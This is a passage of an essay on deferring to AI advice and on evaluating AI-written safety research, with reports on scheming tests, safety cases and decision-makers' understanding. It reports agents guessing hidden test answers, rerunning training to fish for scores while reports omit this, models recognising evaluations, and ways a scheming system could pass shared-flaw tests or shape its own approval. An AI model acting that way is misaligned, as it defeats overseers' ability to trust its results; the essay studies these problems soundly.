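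Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems work without social or economic pressures, which could reduce the conflicts of interest common among human experts. But an AI's developer has customers to keep, and an AI trained on approval is rewarded for answers that please them. A novice should therefore ask who built the system and what its training rewarded, and be especially careful if the AI recommends buying more of its developer's products or loosening people's control over AI.

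Hardwig observes that an expert's bias matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument directly. When an AI exceeds every available expert, everyone has to worry about its biases as laypeople do. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its activations, so an AI's interests are harder to establish than a drug company's.

### Track records

According to Goldman, a track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because novices can often check an answer later that they couldn't have worked out beforehand. In 2000, for example, an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. If a forecaster keeps getting such questions right, novices can conclude that the forecaster has expertise without acquiring any themselves.

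An imperfect source can also be useful if its errors are consistent. Lack and colleagues mention a washing machine whose display always underestimates the time left. Its owner learns from experience how far to trust the display.

This kind of evidence suits superhuman AI better than the other four because the user doesn't have to follow the system's reasoning. But ruling out rare failures takes a long record. If a system fails at a rate *p* and its failures are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, it would get through 300 trials about 5% of the time. A perfect record over 300 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

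A system that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 decisions. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of decisions.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still open | Chance of at least one failure in 100 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

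The middle column gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. After 300 successes, someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of a failure in the next 100 decisions at 25%, which is still high if a single failure would be a disaster. To bring the figure in the last column down to 5%, the system would need about 5,840 trials without a failure, which would take 112 years at one trial a week.

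### Whether a good record carries over

These calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the decisions people will later hand over. That is rarely true, because people can only score tasks whose results they can check, and they also want advice on other tasks.

An AI may be accurate on tasks for which its developers had an answer key, but merely convincing on tasks for which they had only raters' approval. Nobody would record its mistakes on the second kind of task, so its record would stay perfect.

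Some ability probably carries over from one task to another. An AI that has correctly diagnosed thousands of patients can draw on a great deal of medical knowledge, which is likely to make its advice on organising a hospital better informed. But evidence that at most 1% of its diagnoses are wrong does not put any limit on how often its advice on organising hospitals is wrong.

Goldman's eclipse example suggests a better test. A research funder could ask an AI which of 300 projects will produce a result that other laboratories can repeat, seal its answers and score them when the results come in. Nobody could check the answers when the AI gave them, so the test would be closer to situations where people need to defer. The AI would also have to be unaware that it would be scored, but models can recognise an evaluation without mentioning it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Even a successful test would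 cover only questions whose answers eventually become known.

Good performance on low-stakes decisions may also fail to carry over to high-stakes ones, which are rarer and more often without precedent, and which attract rivals and criminals who look for weaknesses. A bank's AI that handles small refunds well has not faced the people who would try to fool it if it approved large transfers.

A source with aims of its own has a reason to behave well while little is at stake. A swindler may repay several small loans to obtain a large one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI is reliable only when the stakes are low. Such an AI would pass 300 low-stakes tests just as a consistently reliable one would, so passing them gives no reason to lower the 1% estimate. People would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that appear high-stakes to the system or an examination of its internal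 activity.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

In 2025 the philosopher Rico Hauswald examined the arguments for and against treating AI systems as *artificial epistemic authorities*, systems whose word carries the kind of weight an expert's does. Moti Mizrahi criticised the attempt to allow for such authorities. In a 2026 reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asked why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

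Philosophers use "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Sailors rightly rely on barometers, which also have no concern for truth. Because a barometer measures only one thing, sailors can find out how well it works. A language model, however, answers questions about almost everything, and its reliability on one subject may reveal little about its reliability on another.

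Lange borrows a definition of authority from Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for someone on a subject if she correctly believes that it is much better placed than she is and that it is able and prepared to help her reach her goal, such as forming true beliefs. The source needs neither beliefs nor an intention to communicate, so an AI that reads X-rays better than doctors do could qualify.

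Others think being right more often is not enough. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities*, hold that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, though a person and an AI working together can form an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to a critic who makes a similar argument by saying that an AI could be a source of authority without being an expert. They also think something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

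For someone deciding what to believe, accountability matters more than the label. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that most accounts of scientific collaboration require trust between people who can be held accountable for what they do. Each of the 99 physicists had a reputation to lose. An AI model has no career that a false result could end, so people who rely on it need another reason to expect care. Making its developer liable for mistakes could provide one, if somebody notices them.

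### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski holds that someone who has found a real authority on a question should stop relying on their own reasons about it. The fact that the authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* quotes her. This view, known as *preemption*, applies whatever the authority believes, so if the authority had come to the opposite conclusion, the person would have had reason to believe that instead.

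The main argument for preemption is that mixing in a less reliable opinion makes the result worse. Suppose an AI answers 99% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, a doctor answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 30% of the questions, and the AI is right in nearly 98% of those disagreements. If the doctor overrules the AI in a random tenth of these disagreements, accuracy falls from 99% to 96.1%, and patients get almost four times as many wrong answers.

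A doctor who weighed the two opinions correctly would follow the AI every time in this example, but she would be a little less confident when she disagreed with it (97.7%) than when she agreed (99.6%). She could spend her time on the cases where they disagreed. Weighing is therefore better in theory, but replacing one's opinion with the AI's protects people who overrate their own judgement.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor has no information the AI lacks. If she notices that the scan belongs to another patient, the AI's 99% record is irrelevant, and a rule requiring her to ignore her own reasons would be dangerous.

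Christoph Jäger raises another difficulty in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). Sometimes a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. A student who has worked through a proof and then hears that a great mathematician accepts it should still believe the theorem because of the proof. If she believed it only because the mathematician does, she would give up understanding for deference. Jennifer Lackey concludes in *To preempt or not to preempt* that neither adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor replacing one's own with them works as a general policy.

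Persuasive AI makes Zagzebski's test for authority harder to apply. She thinks people may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that deferring would make their belief more likely to survive their own reflection. Zagzebski (2017) defends this in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* by saying that people can't get outside their own minds, so surviving reflection is ultimately the only test they have. But an AI that can answer every doubt could help a false belief survive for a long time.

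Lange argues for weighing. He thinks that people should normally defer strongly to an AI with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider their deference if:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- they have reasons of their own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

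These conditions work well for an AI that reads one type of scan. They are harder to apply to a superhuman system, because no human is comparably reliable and another AI may share its errors. Lange suggests giving the AI any reason it may have missed and asking it to reassess. That can help, but the AI may abandon a correct answer.

He also hopes that his approach will stop experts from losing their skills, since they must stay alert for exceptions. But alertness alone may not be enough, because a radiologist who has agreed with an AI on hundreds of scans gets little practice at spotting its mistakes. She would probably do better to read some scans before seeing the AI's answer.

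Lange acknowledges that few current systems easily meet his standard. Medical imaging systems come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical trials, work on a well-defined task and give doctors a way to question odd results.

### Moral questions

Many philosophers think that deferring about right and wrong is worse than deferring about facts. One reason, from Hills, is that a person who does the right thing because a priest said so hasn't responded to what makes it right. Another is that moral advisers lack the usual kind of track record. No event will show whether it was wrong to close a village school in the way that a visible eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction. Sarah McGrath has argued that this lack of an independent check makes moral experts hard to identify.

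People also tend to see one another as equals in moral matters. Hardwig gives the expert the last word in conversations with laypeople, but he treats moral reasoning as a dialogue between people who presume they are equals. A manager who fires someone owes that person her reasons, and "the system advised it" is a poor answer even if the advice was right.

David Enoch defends moral deference by considering the people a decision affects. Suppose an official wrongs one asylum seeker in ten and knows that an adviser would wrong only one in twenty. Over 1,000 cases, she would wrong 50 more people by judging for herself than by deferring, and those people would have good reason to prefer that she defer. Paulina Sliwa adds that asking a friend for moral advice is not odd, especially when people suspect that self-interest is biasing their judgement.

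Both replies are convincing when the adviser is more reliable and the person has grounds to think so. She may have spent twenty years watching a friend make difficult choices. With an AI, she could check whether its verdict changes when she changes the names of the people involved or the order of the facts. A change would be a bad sign, but an AI could give the same verdict every time and still be wrong.

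Someone deciding whether to defer to an AI might count how often people later come to agree with it. Their agreement would be good evidence of the AI's reliability if they had reached their views without its influence. If the AI had spent months persuading them, their agreement would mostly measure its persuasiveness.

But deference is often unnecessary in moral matters, because a good adviser can point out a consideration that the person missed. An official may not have noticed that a new appointment system excludes people without telephones. Once an AI tells her, she can see for herself why this is unfair. She doesn't have to defer on that point, though she still can't tell whether the AI has left anything out.

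### Strategic decisions

Strategic advice combines predictions with judgements about what to aim for. Whether a company should leave a country may depend on next year's tariffs and on how much the company owes its employees there. An AI could build a track record of predicting tariffs, but not of judging what the company owes. It helps to ask for the predictions and the judgements separately, because a single recommendation doesn't show how much it depends on each.

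Even the predictive part is hard to score. A good plan can fail through bad luck, and nobody sees what would have happened under the plan they rejected. Suppose a capable executive's major decisions turn out well 60% of the time and an AI's would turn out well 70% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 140 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage. A company that makes four such decisions a year would need 35 years, and the AI would have changed many times by then. Written records of what the company expected when it deferred would help, but it would still have only four decisions a year to score.

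*Credible LLMs*, a 2025 slide presentation, proposes that AI advice aim to give people relevant reasons to weigh, rather than potentially conclusive reasons for acting. This less demanding role leaves the decision with the person and doesn't require the AI to share all her values. But the AI can still determine the decision by choosing which reasons to mention. An executive who reads five accurate reasons for leaving a country may not learn of a sixth reason that would have persuaded her to stay.

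Good grounds for deferring may not be enough for governments. *Epistemology and Politics of AI* identifies several problems with assuming that if a decision-maker is justified in relying on machine learning, its use is also politically justified. A minister may know that an AI's forecasts have been excellent for ten years, but a citizen who loses a benefit because of one of them may reasonably want a reason that she can examine and contest.

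## AI-written safety research that its reviewers cannot evaluate

AI developers may soon have to decide how far to defer to AI systems about AI safety. Their models already write code, run experiments and monitor other models, and developers plan to give them a growing share of the research on whether their successors are safe. People would approve the results, but they might approve a reassuring one that is wrong, even if every AI system involved was trying to help.

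The main reason for using AI for safety research is speed. If only people do this research, it could fall far behind the work of making AI more capable. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025. Meanwhile, AI is speeding up capabilities work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026.

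### How the plan would work

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could take over this research one generation at a time. Researchers first build an agent that can run safety experiments, and they confirm that it isn't *scheming*, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of this agent then help people align the next, more capable agent and check whether it is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the new agent joins the research and helps assess its own successor.

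Each round ends with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The estimate has to show that the risk is low and be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the systems given a 1% chance of scheming are scheming. If the next agent will do safety research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to evaluate that research.

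At first, people would set the research goals, judge whether results hold outside the laboratory and combine the evidence. Later, AI agents would invent the methods and metrics and write more of the assessments. People would then be more like a funding body reading reports on its grants.

### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are concerned with honest AI-written safety research that looks convincing but contains serious errors nobody notices. They set aside two other problems. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or the agents and their human colleagues could fail to find a way to align the next system and know that they had failed.

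They expect these errors in *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack a precise test and still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, though few could define exactly what makes it one. It is much harder to judge whether an honesty test on a weak model provides any evidence about a stronger one.

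Safety researchers face many such judgements because they can't directly measure what they care about. They can't give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Instead they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the system. Even routine work involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario and how to describe what it finds.

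Human researchers make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors in AI research would be harder to find:

1. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
2. Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that researchers are testing it.
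3. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes it harder to see how results depend on one another.
5. The research may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Nobody has measured whether AI research contains more errors than human research after people have reviewed both. Agents could help reviewers by keeping a record of every failed experiment, which human researchers seldom publish, and by repeating an experiment with little effort when a reviewer doubts it. But these advantages help less when the mistake is in the choice of what to measure. If an agent invents a flawed metric for honesty, all later work that tries to improve scores on that metric will inherit the flaw.

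### Five tests with one flaw

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is accurate. Suppose a developer runs five tests for scheming, each of which misses a scheming system 10% of the time. If the tests miss independently, the chance that all five miss is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss, the chance that all five miss is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times higher.

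The shared flaw might be that 5% of scheming systems can recognise all five tests and behave well during them. Each test could still miss 10% of scheming systems, including this 5%. A developer who checked the tests one at a time would find the same 10% miss rate whether or not the tests shared a flaw.

Whether the tests share the flaw could change a decision. Suppose a safe system would always pass, and the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that this system is scheming. After five passes, that chance falls to one in 400,000 if the tests are independent, but only to about 1.2% if they share the flaw. A hundred more tests with the same flaw would hardly reduce the 1.2%, whereas one more test that does not share the flaw, but also misses 10% of scheming systems, would reduce it to about 0.1%.

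Comparing the tests in pairs may not reveal the problem either. Suppose tests A and B each miss half of all scheming systems, independently of each other, and test C misses a system whenever A and B both catch it or both miss it. Any two of the tests look independent, but a quarter of scheming systems get past all three, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent.

When studies share a flaw, it is often an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers together may provide little more evidence than one. Results can also fail together when a system gains a new ability. If an agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

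A reviewer could ask an AI to pick the few papers that matter most, but she would then be deferring to its choice. Safety engineers draw diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which helps with the links people know about. Most forms of debate don't solve the problem, because they break a claim into deductive steps and don't provide a way to combine correlated probabilities.

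Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. They would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original research's conclusions. Reviewers would have much less to read, but a mistake running through the original research could survive in the new studies, because they are scored on agreement with the original conclusions.

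### Why science usually recovers

Scientists have often been wrong as a group. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This mistake was safe because physicists could keep testing their theories and nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

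Fields such as psychology, whose theories are harder to test, correct errors more slowly. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud but helped support a theory that guided the field for nearly twenty years.

Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on this kind of correction. If an overall safety assessment is too optimistic, people may find out only after deploying a dangerous system, when it may be too late to fix the mistake. An error in research on making AI more capable usually does less harm, because the developer loses time and money and tries again.

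The argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm. Developers can recover and learn from many mistakes about weaker systems, but methods that work when misbehaviour is easy to catch may fail on a system that can hide it.

### Judging the work and judging its author

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can look into the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews of the book.

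Most people judge a claim by both its content and its source. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it, so his story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who can catch an agent's honest mistakes but not its deliberate ones can still rely on her review if she has good evidence that the agent isn't trying to deceive her.

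Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In some research, success means improving a number, such as how often a model gives in to flattery.
- In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, people interpret experiments, test predictions and check proofs.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and they often continue to disagree.

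He expects much safety research to resemble normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Experiments on AI models are also faster than most experiments in biology, and researchers can look inside the models. He is less confident about conceptual safety research, which includes working out what could go wrong and planning an overall strategy.

He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways to evaluate the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can use the model to reach the same results. Developers could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to predict how it will do on problems too hard to check. However, a scheming model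 could behave well on the problems people can check and mislead them about the rest.

Formal proof can help with some of this work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that agents at the safety company Resolution wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean to formalise the resolution of singularities, a mathematical result the company hopes to use in studying how AI models generalise from their training. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. Lean can confirm the mathematics, but not that a particular AI system is safe.

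Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less than they first appear to. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into a judgement about risk. He also aims first for AI that matches the best human safety researchers, and its work should be easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. The two views differ mainly on how much conceptual research people would need from AI before they could trust it to do such research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of this initial research themselves.

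But even experiments depend on conceptual work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) classes the design of tests and metrics as conceptual and says it is often the hardest part of experimental safety research. Carlsmith's optimism therefore seems more justified for improving a known method than for judging whether the combined evidence shows that a system is safe.

### Research with a score

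AI agents already do very well on some safety problems that have a clear measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

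The agents found their methods on a task of predicting which chat replies people prefer. In tests on other tasks, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and found no statistically significant improvement. The high score was therefore weak evidence that the method would work where a developer would need it.

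*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents also found ways to cheat, such as working out some of the hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified the cheating, but none of them had predicted the tricks. They could still understand the agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results.

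In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Claude looked for ways to train each one out of a model, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on larger models. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. This comparison exaggerates Claude's advantage, since the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

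Anthropic also tried something close to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But people had already built the tests that defined success, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test.

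Both studies provide some evidence of correlated research. In the first, agents that were not given different starting directions soon converged on similar ideas. In the second, 98% of the proposed methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. If that technique taught models to pass the tests without making them less sycophantic elsewhere, nearly all the methods would fail together. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them, but this figure includes only the cheating that another AI noticed.

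### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that had no automatic score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the characters that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

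The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering and started with sensible hypotheses, but they tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. They gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses within hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying a new approach. The researchers found no significant cheating.

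One agent tried a few internal signals from a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake in a safety assessment would be to conclude that a system isn't scheming because a few tests found nothing. The agent's own AI reviewer had raised a similar objection, so AI reviewers may be able to catch such errors. But both papers in the experiment were poor, so it couldn't show whether the reviewers would also reject good ones.

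Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the researchers have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that required new ideas but had a numerical score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

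Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention its own reruns. The reports would have misled someone who read nothing else, though they weren't directly false. Epoch's researchers found the problem because they could read the models' working and compare the models' results with those of a known method.

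These results may soon be out of date. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people made a training script run faster with help from AI. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Newer models also did better on Epoch's own task but still fell short of the human method, even though they had probably seen that method in training. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that neither model met Epoch's standard for employees on its everyday work. That work includes graphic design as well as planning research projects, so this is only weak evidence about safety research.

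### Testing the reviewers

These experiments measure how well agents do research, not whether people would notice a serious error in an overall safety assessment. Anthropic's studies used benchmarks to determine which methods had worked. Kirgis and colleagues relied on human judgement, but their graders had spent months on the same questions and the papers were obviously weak. Reviewers of superhuman research would have neither advantage. Better agents could therefore make the problem worse by writing papers that still contain errors but no longer look weak.

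Bowkis and colleagues propose testing the reviewers. One team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and another would look for them with AI help. Suppose the reviewers find 36 of 40 planted errors, along with 18 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers have caught 90% of each, and about two unplanted errors remain. But if they caught only half of the unplanted errors, 18 remain. To tell these cases apart, researchers could use finished projects whose mistakes have since come to light, or subjects that experts can judge but the reviewers can't.

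## What executives and officials need to grasp before they decide

Specialists review safety research, but the chief executive or minister who acts on their findings usually isn't one and has less time than they do. She also has to answer for the result, perhaps to a board, a regulator or a court. If she waits for better evidence, as a scientist can, she has in effect chosen to leave things as they are.

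She mostly knows the system through documents, some of which an AI may have written. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI agent working inside a company could influence its own approval by shaping the review, making the safety case too complicated to grasp or creating pressure to accept it. Even if the agent is honest, she still relies on a long chain of people. In one of their examples, a chief executive defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. If each level below the chief executive passes on an important warning 90% of the time, it reaches the chief executive only 73% of the time.

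### Executives who consult AI

In an experiment that Harvard Business Review published in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to peers. Those who used ChatGPT were more optimistic and more overconfident than those who talked to peers, and their forecasts were less accurate (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

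The accuracy result depends partly on how Nvidia's share price happened to move. Suppose the price is $100, and the ChatGPT users forecast $110 while the others forecast $103. If the price ends at $101, the ChatGPT users are off by $9 and the others by $2. If it ends at $112, the errors are reversed. The difference in optimism doesn't depend on the final price, but some of it may exist because the peers talked one another out of high forecasts.

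A Harvard Business School study by Charles C.Y. Wang suggests one way that AI advice can become too optimistic. ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek each analysed about 5,000 Chinese companies. According to Boing Boing's *Harvard*, ChatGPT projected share prices 12.5% higher than DeepSeek did, and its forecast errors were 13% larger. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT's training data, which contained few of the negative stories that Chinese media had published about these companies. An executive who read ChatGPT's analysis might have found nothing wrong with it, because the problem was missing information. Comparing it with DeepSeek's would have shown her that the models disagreed, but not which was right.

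AI has also outperformed people at business decisions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a simulation of the car industry in which AI beat human participants on market share and profitability but coped badly with unpredictable events. AI models have improved a lot since these studies, so the results are weak evidence of how good AI advice is now. The studies also measured how well forecasts and decisions turned out, which doesn't show whether an executive following the advice would understand it.

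### Four things to understand

Barrett and colleagues propose that a decision-maker write a *Personal Understanding Statement*, which claims that she understands enough to make a particular decision. Other people can then challenge that claim, as they would challenge a claim that the system is safe. She needs to understand four things:

1. **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe.
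2. **The system in context:** what the system is and where it will operate.
3. **The decision:** what it is for and what happens if it is wrong.
4. **The choice of decision:** why she is making this decision instead of another.

Failing the fourth can make the other three irrelevant. An official might understand every argument for letting an AI decide all benefit claims, yet never ask whether it could start with the simplest tenth of them. Barrett and colleagues therefore fail the whole statement if it fails on the choice of decision.

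For each of the four, the decision-maker should have five abilities. Suppose the director of a water company has to decide whether an AI system may open and close valves without an operator's approval. The safety case relies on a separate monitor that blocks dangerous instructions. To show that she understands the safety justification, she should be able to:

- **reason**, by tracing how the monitor's test results support the claim that the system is safe;
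- **explain** the case in her own words to someone who doubts it;
- **predict** how the case would change if the company connected a second city to the system;
- **challenge** it, for instance by asking whether the monitor and the AI could make the same mistake;
- **revise** it, by saying what would have to change for the case to support her decision, and whether that is feasible.

Barrett and colleagues suggest tests that would be hard to pass by memorising a briefing. The director might have to defend the safety case without AI help, or respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. Barrett and colleagues suspect the ability to predict will be especially important. A briefing that gives the reasons for a decision still can't cover every change a questioner might think of.

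### Recording what she does not understand

No director could understand every part of such a case herself, so she labels each part *direct grasp* or *warranted deference*. A part counts as direct grasp if she can reconstruct and defend it on her own. If she defers, she has to write down her reasons.

She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand. For each item, she records how well she understands it (not at all, its role only, partly or fully) and whether her decision depends on understanding it. She doesn't need to learn more about an item unless her decision depends on it, in which case she has to learn more, defer to the AI and state her reasons, or refuse to decide.

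According to the safety case, the monitor blocks 99% of dangerous instructions, but suppose the director doesn't understand how the supplier tested it. Her engineers expect the AI to issue about ten dangerous instructions a year, and the company could cope with one reaching the valves every four years. At 99%, one would get through every ten years, which the company could cope with, but at 80%, two would get through every year. Her decision therefore depends on whether the test was reliable, and she learns that the supplier's own AI wrote the test cases.

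She asks an independent laboratory to write 300 new dangerous instructions, and the monitor blocks 298 of them. This gives her 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 2.1% of such instructions, which would mean at most one getting through every five years or so. Her entry might then read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What don't I understand? | How the laboratory designed its test |
| How far do I grasp it? | Its role only |
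| Does my decision depend on it? | Yes, because the monitor must miss no more than 2.5% of dangerous instructions |
| How have I resolved it? | Warranted deference |
| Why do I trust the source? | The laboratory is independent of the supplier and wrote instructions the supplier had never seen |
| What if the source is wrong? | If the monitor really misses 20%, two dangerous instructions a year will reach the valves |

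The director might also record that she doesn't know how the monitor works internally, and that this doesn't matter because she only needs to know how much it blocks. That judgement would be riskier than it looks, because the laboratory's instructions may differ from the ones the AI will issue, and someone who knew how the monitor worked might realise that it would miss the AI's. Deciding whether missing knowledge matters takes some understanding of what is missing, so she would be wise to have an outside expert answer that question too.

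Barrett and colleagues offer two further ways to find gaps. Safety engineers already search for hazards with fixed lists of prompts, such as "more" or "late", and a decision-maker could apply similar prompts to each claim in a safety case. She should also write down any unease and look for its cause, which might be an awkward fact that was given too little weight in the safety case. If she is still uneasy after the search, her unease counts as an objection to the case.

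### A trial without real decision-makers

A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, playing the roles of experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind, the model's developer, had published a safety case arguing that the model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm.

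The team found that RobotCorp couldn't rely on this case. It covered only use inside Google, where Google's own staff and controls would oversee the model. It also concerned severe harm, which an earlier review had taken to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team first narrowed the decision from general use of the model to a coding agent for product developers, then changed it to whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls and more evidence before deploying anything.

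When team members prepared their understanding statements, they had to admit that they still didn't understand parts of a case they had helped to build. A chief executive who had only read the case would presumably have understood less.

Barrett and colleagues did not test the method on real decision-makers. They designed tests of understanding for RobotCorp's executives, but nobody took them, so the trial provides no evidence that executives would pass or that those who passed would make better decisions. Researchers could test this by giving executives safety cases with planted flaws, asking half of them to complete a statement first, and comparing how many flawed systems each group approved.

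Time would also be a problem, because four things to understand and five abilities make 20 combinations to cover. An executive with a decision due on Friday might ask an AI to write the whole statement for her. Unless someone questioned her in person, the statement would be no better evidence of her understanding than an AI-written safety case.

### When an AI's strategy baffles a commander

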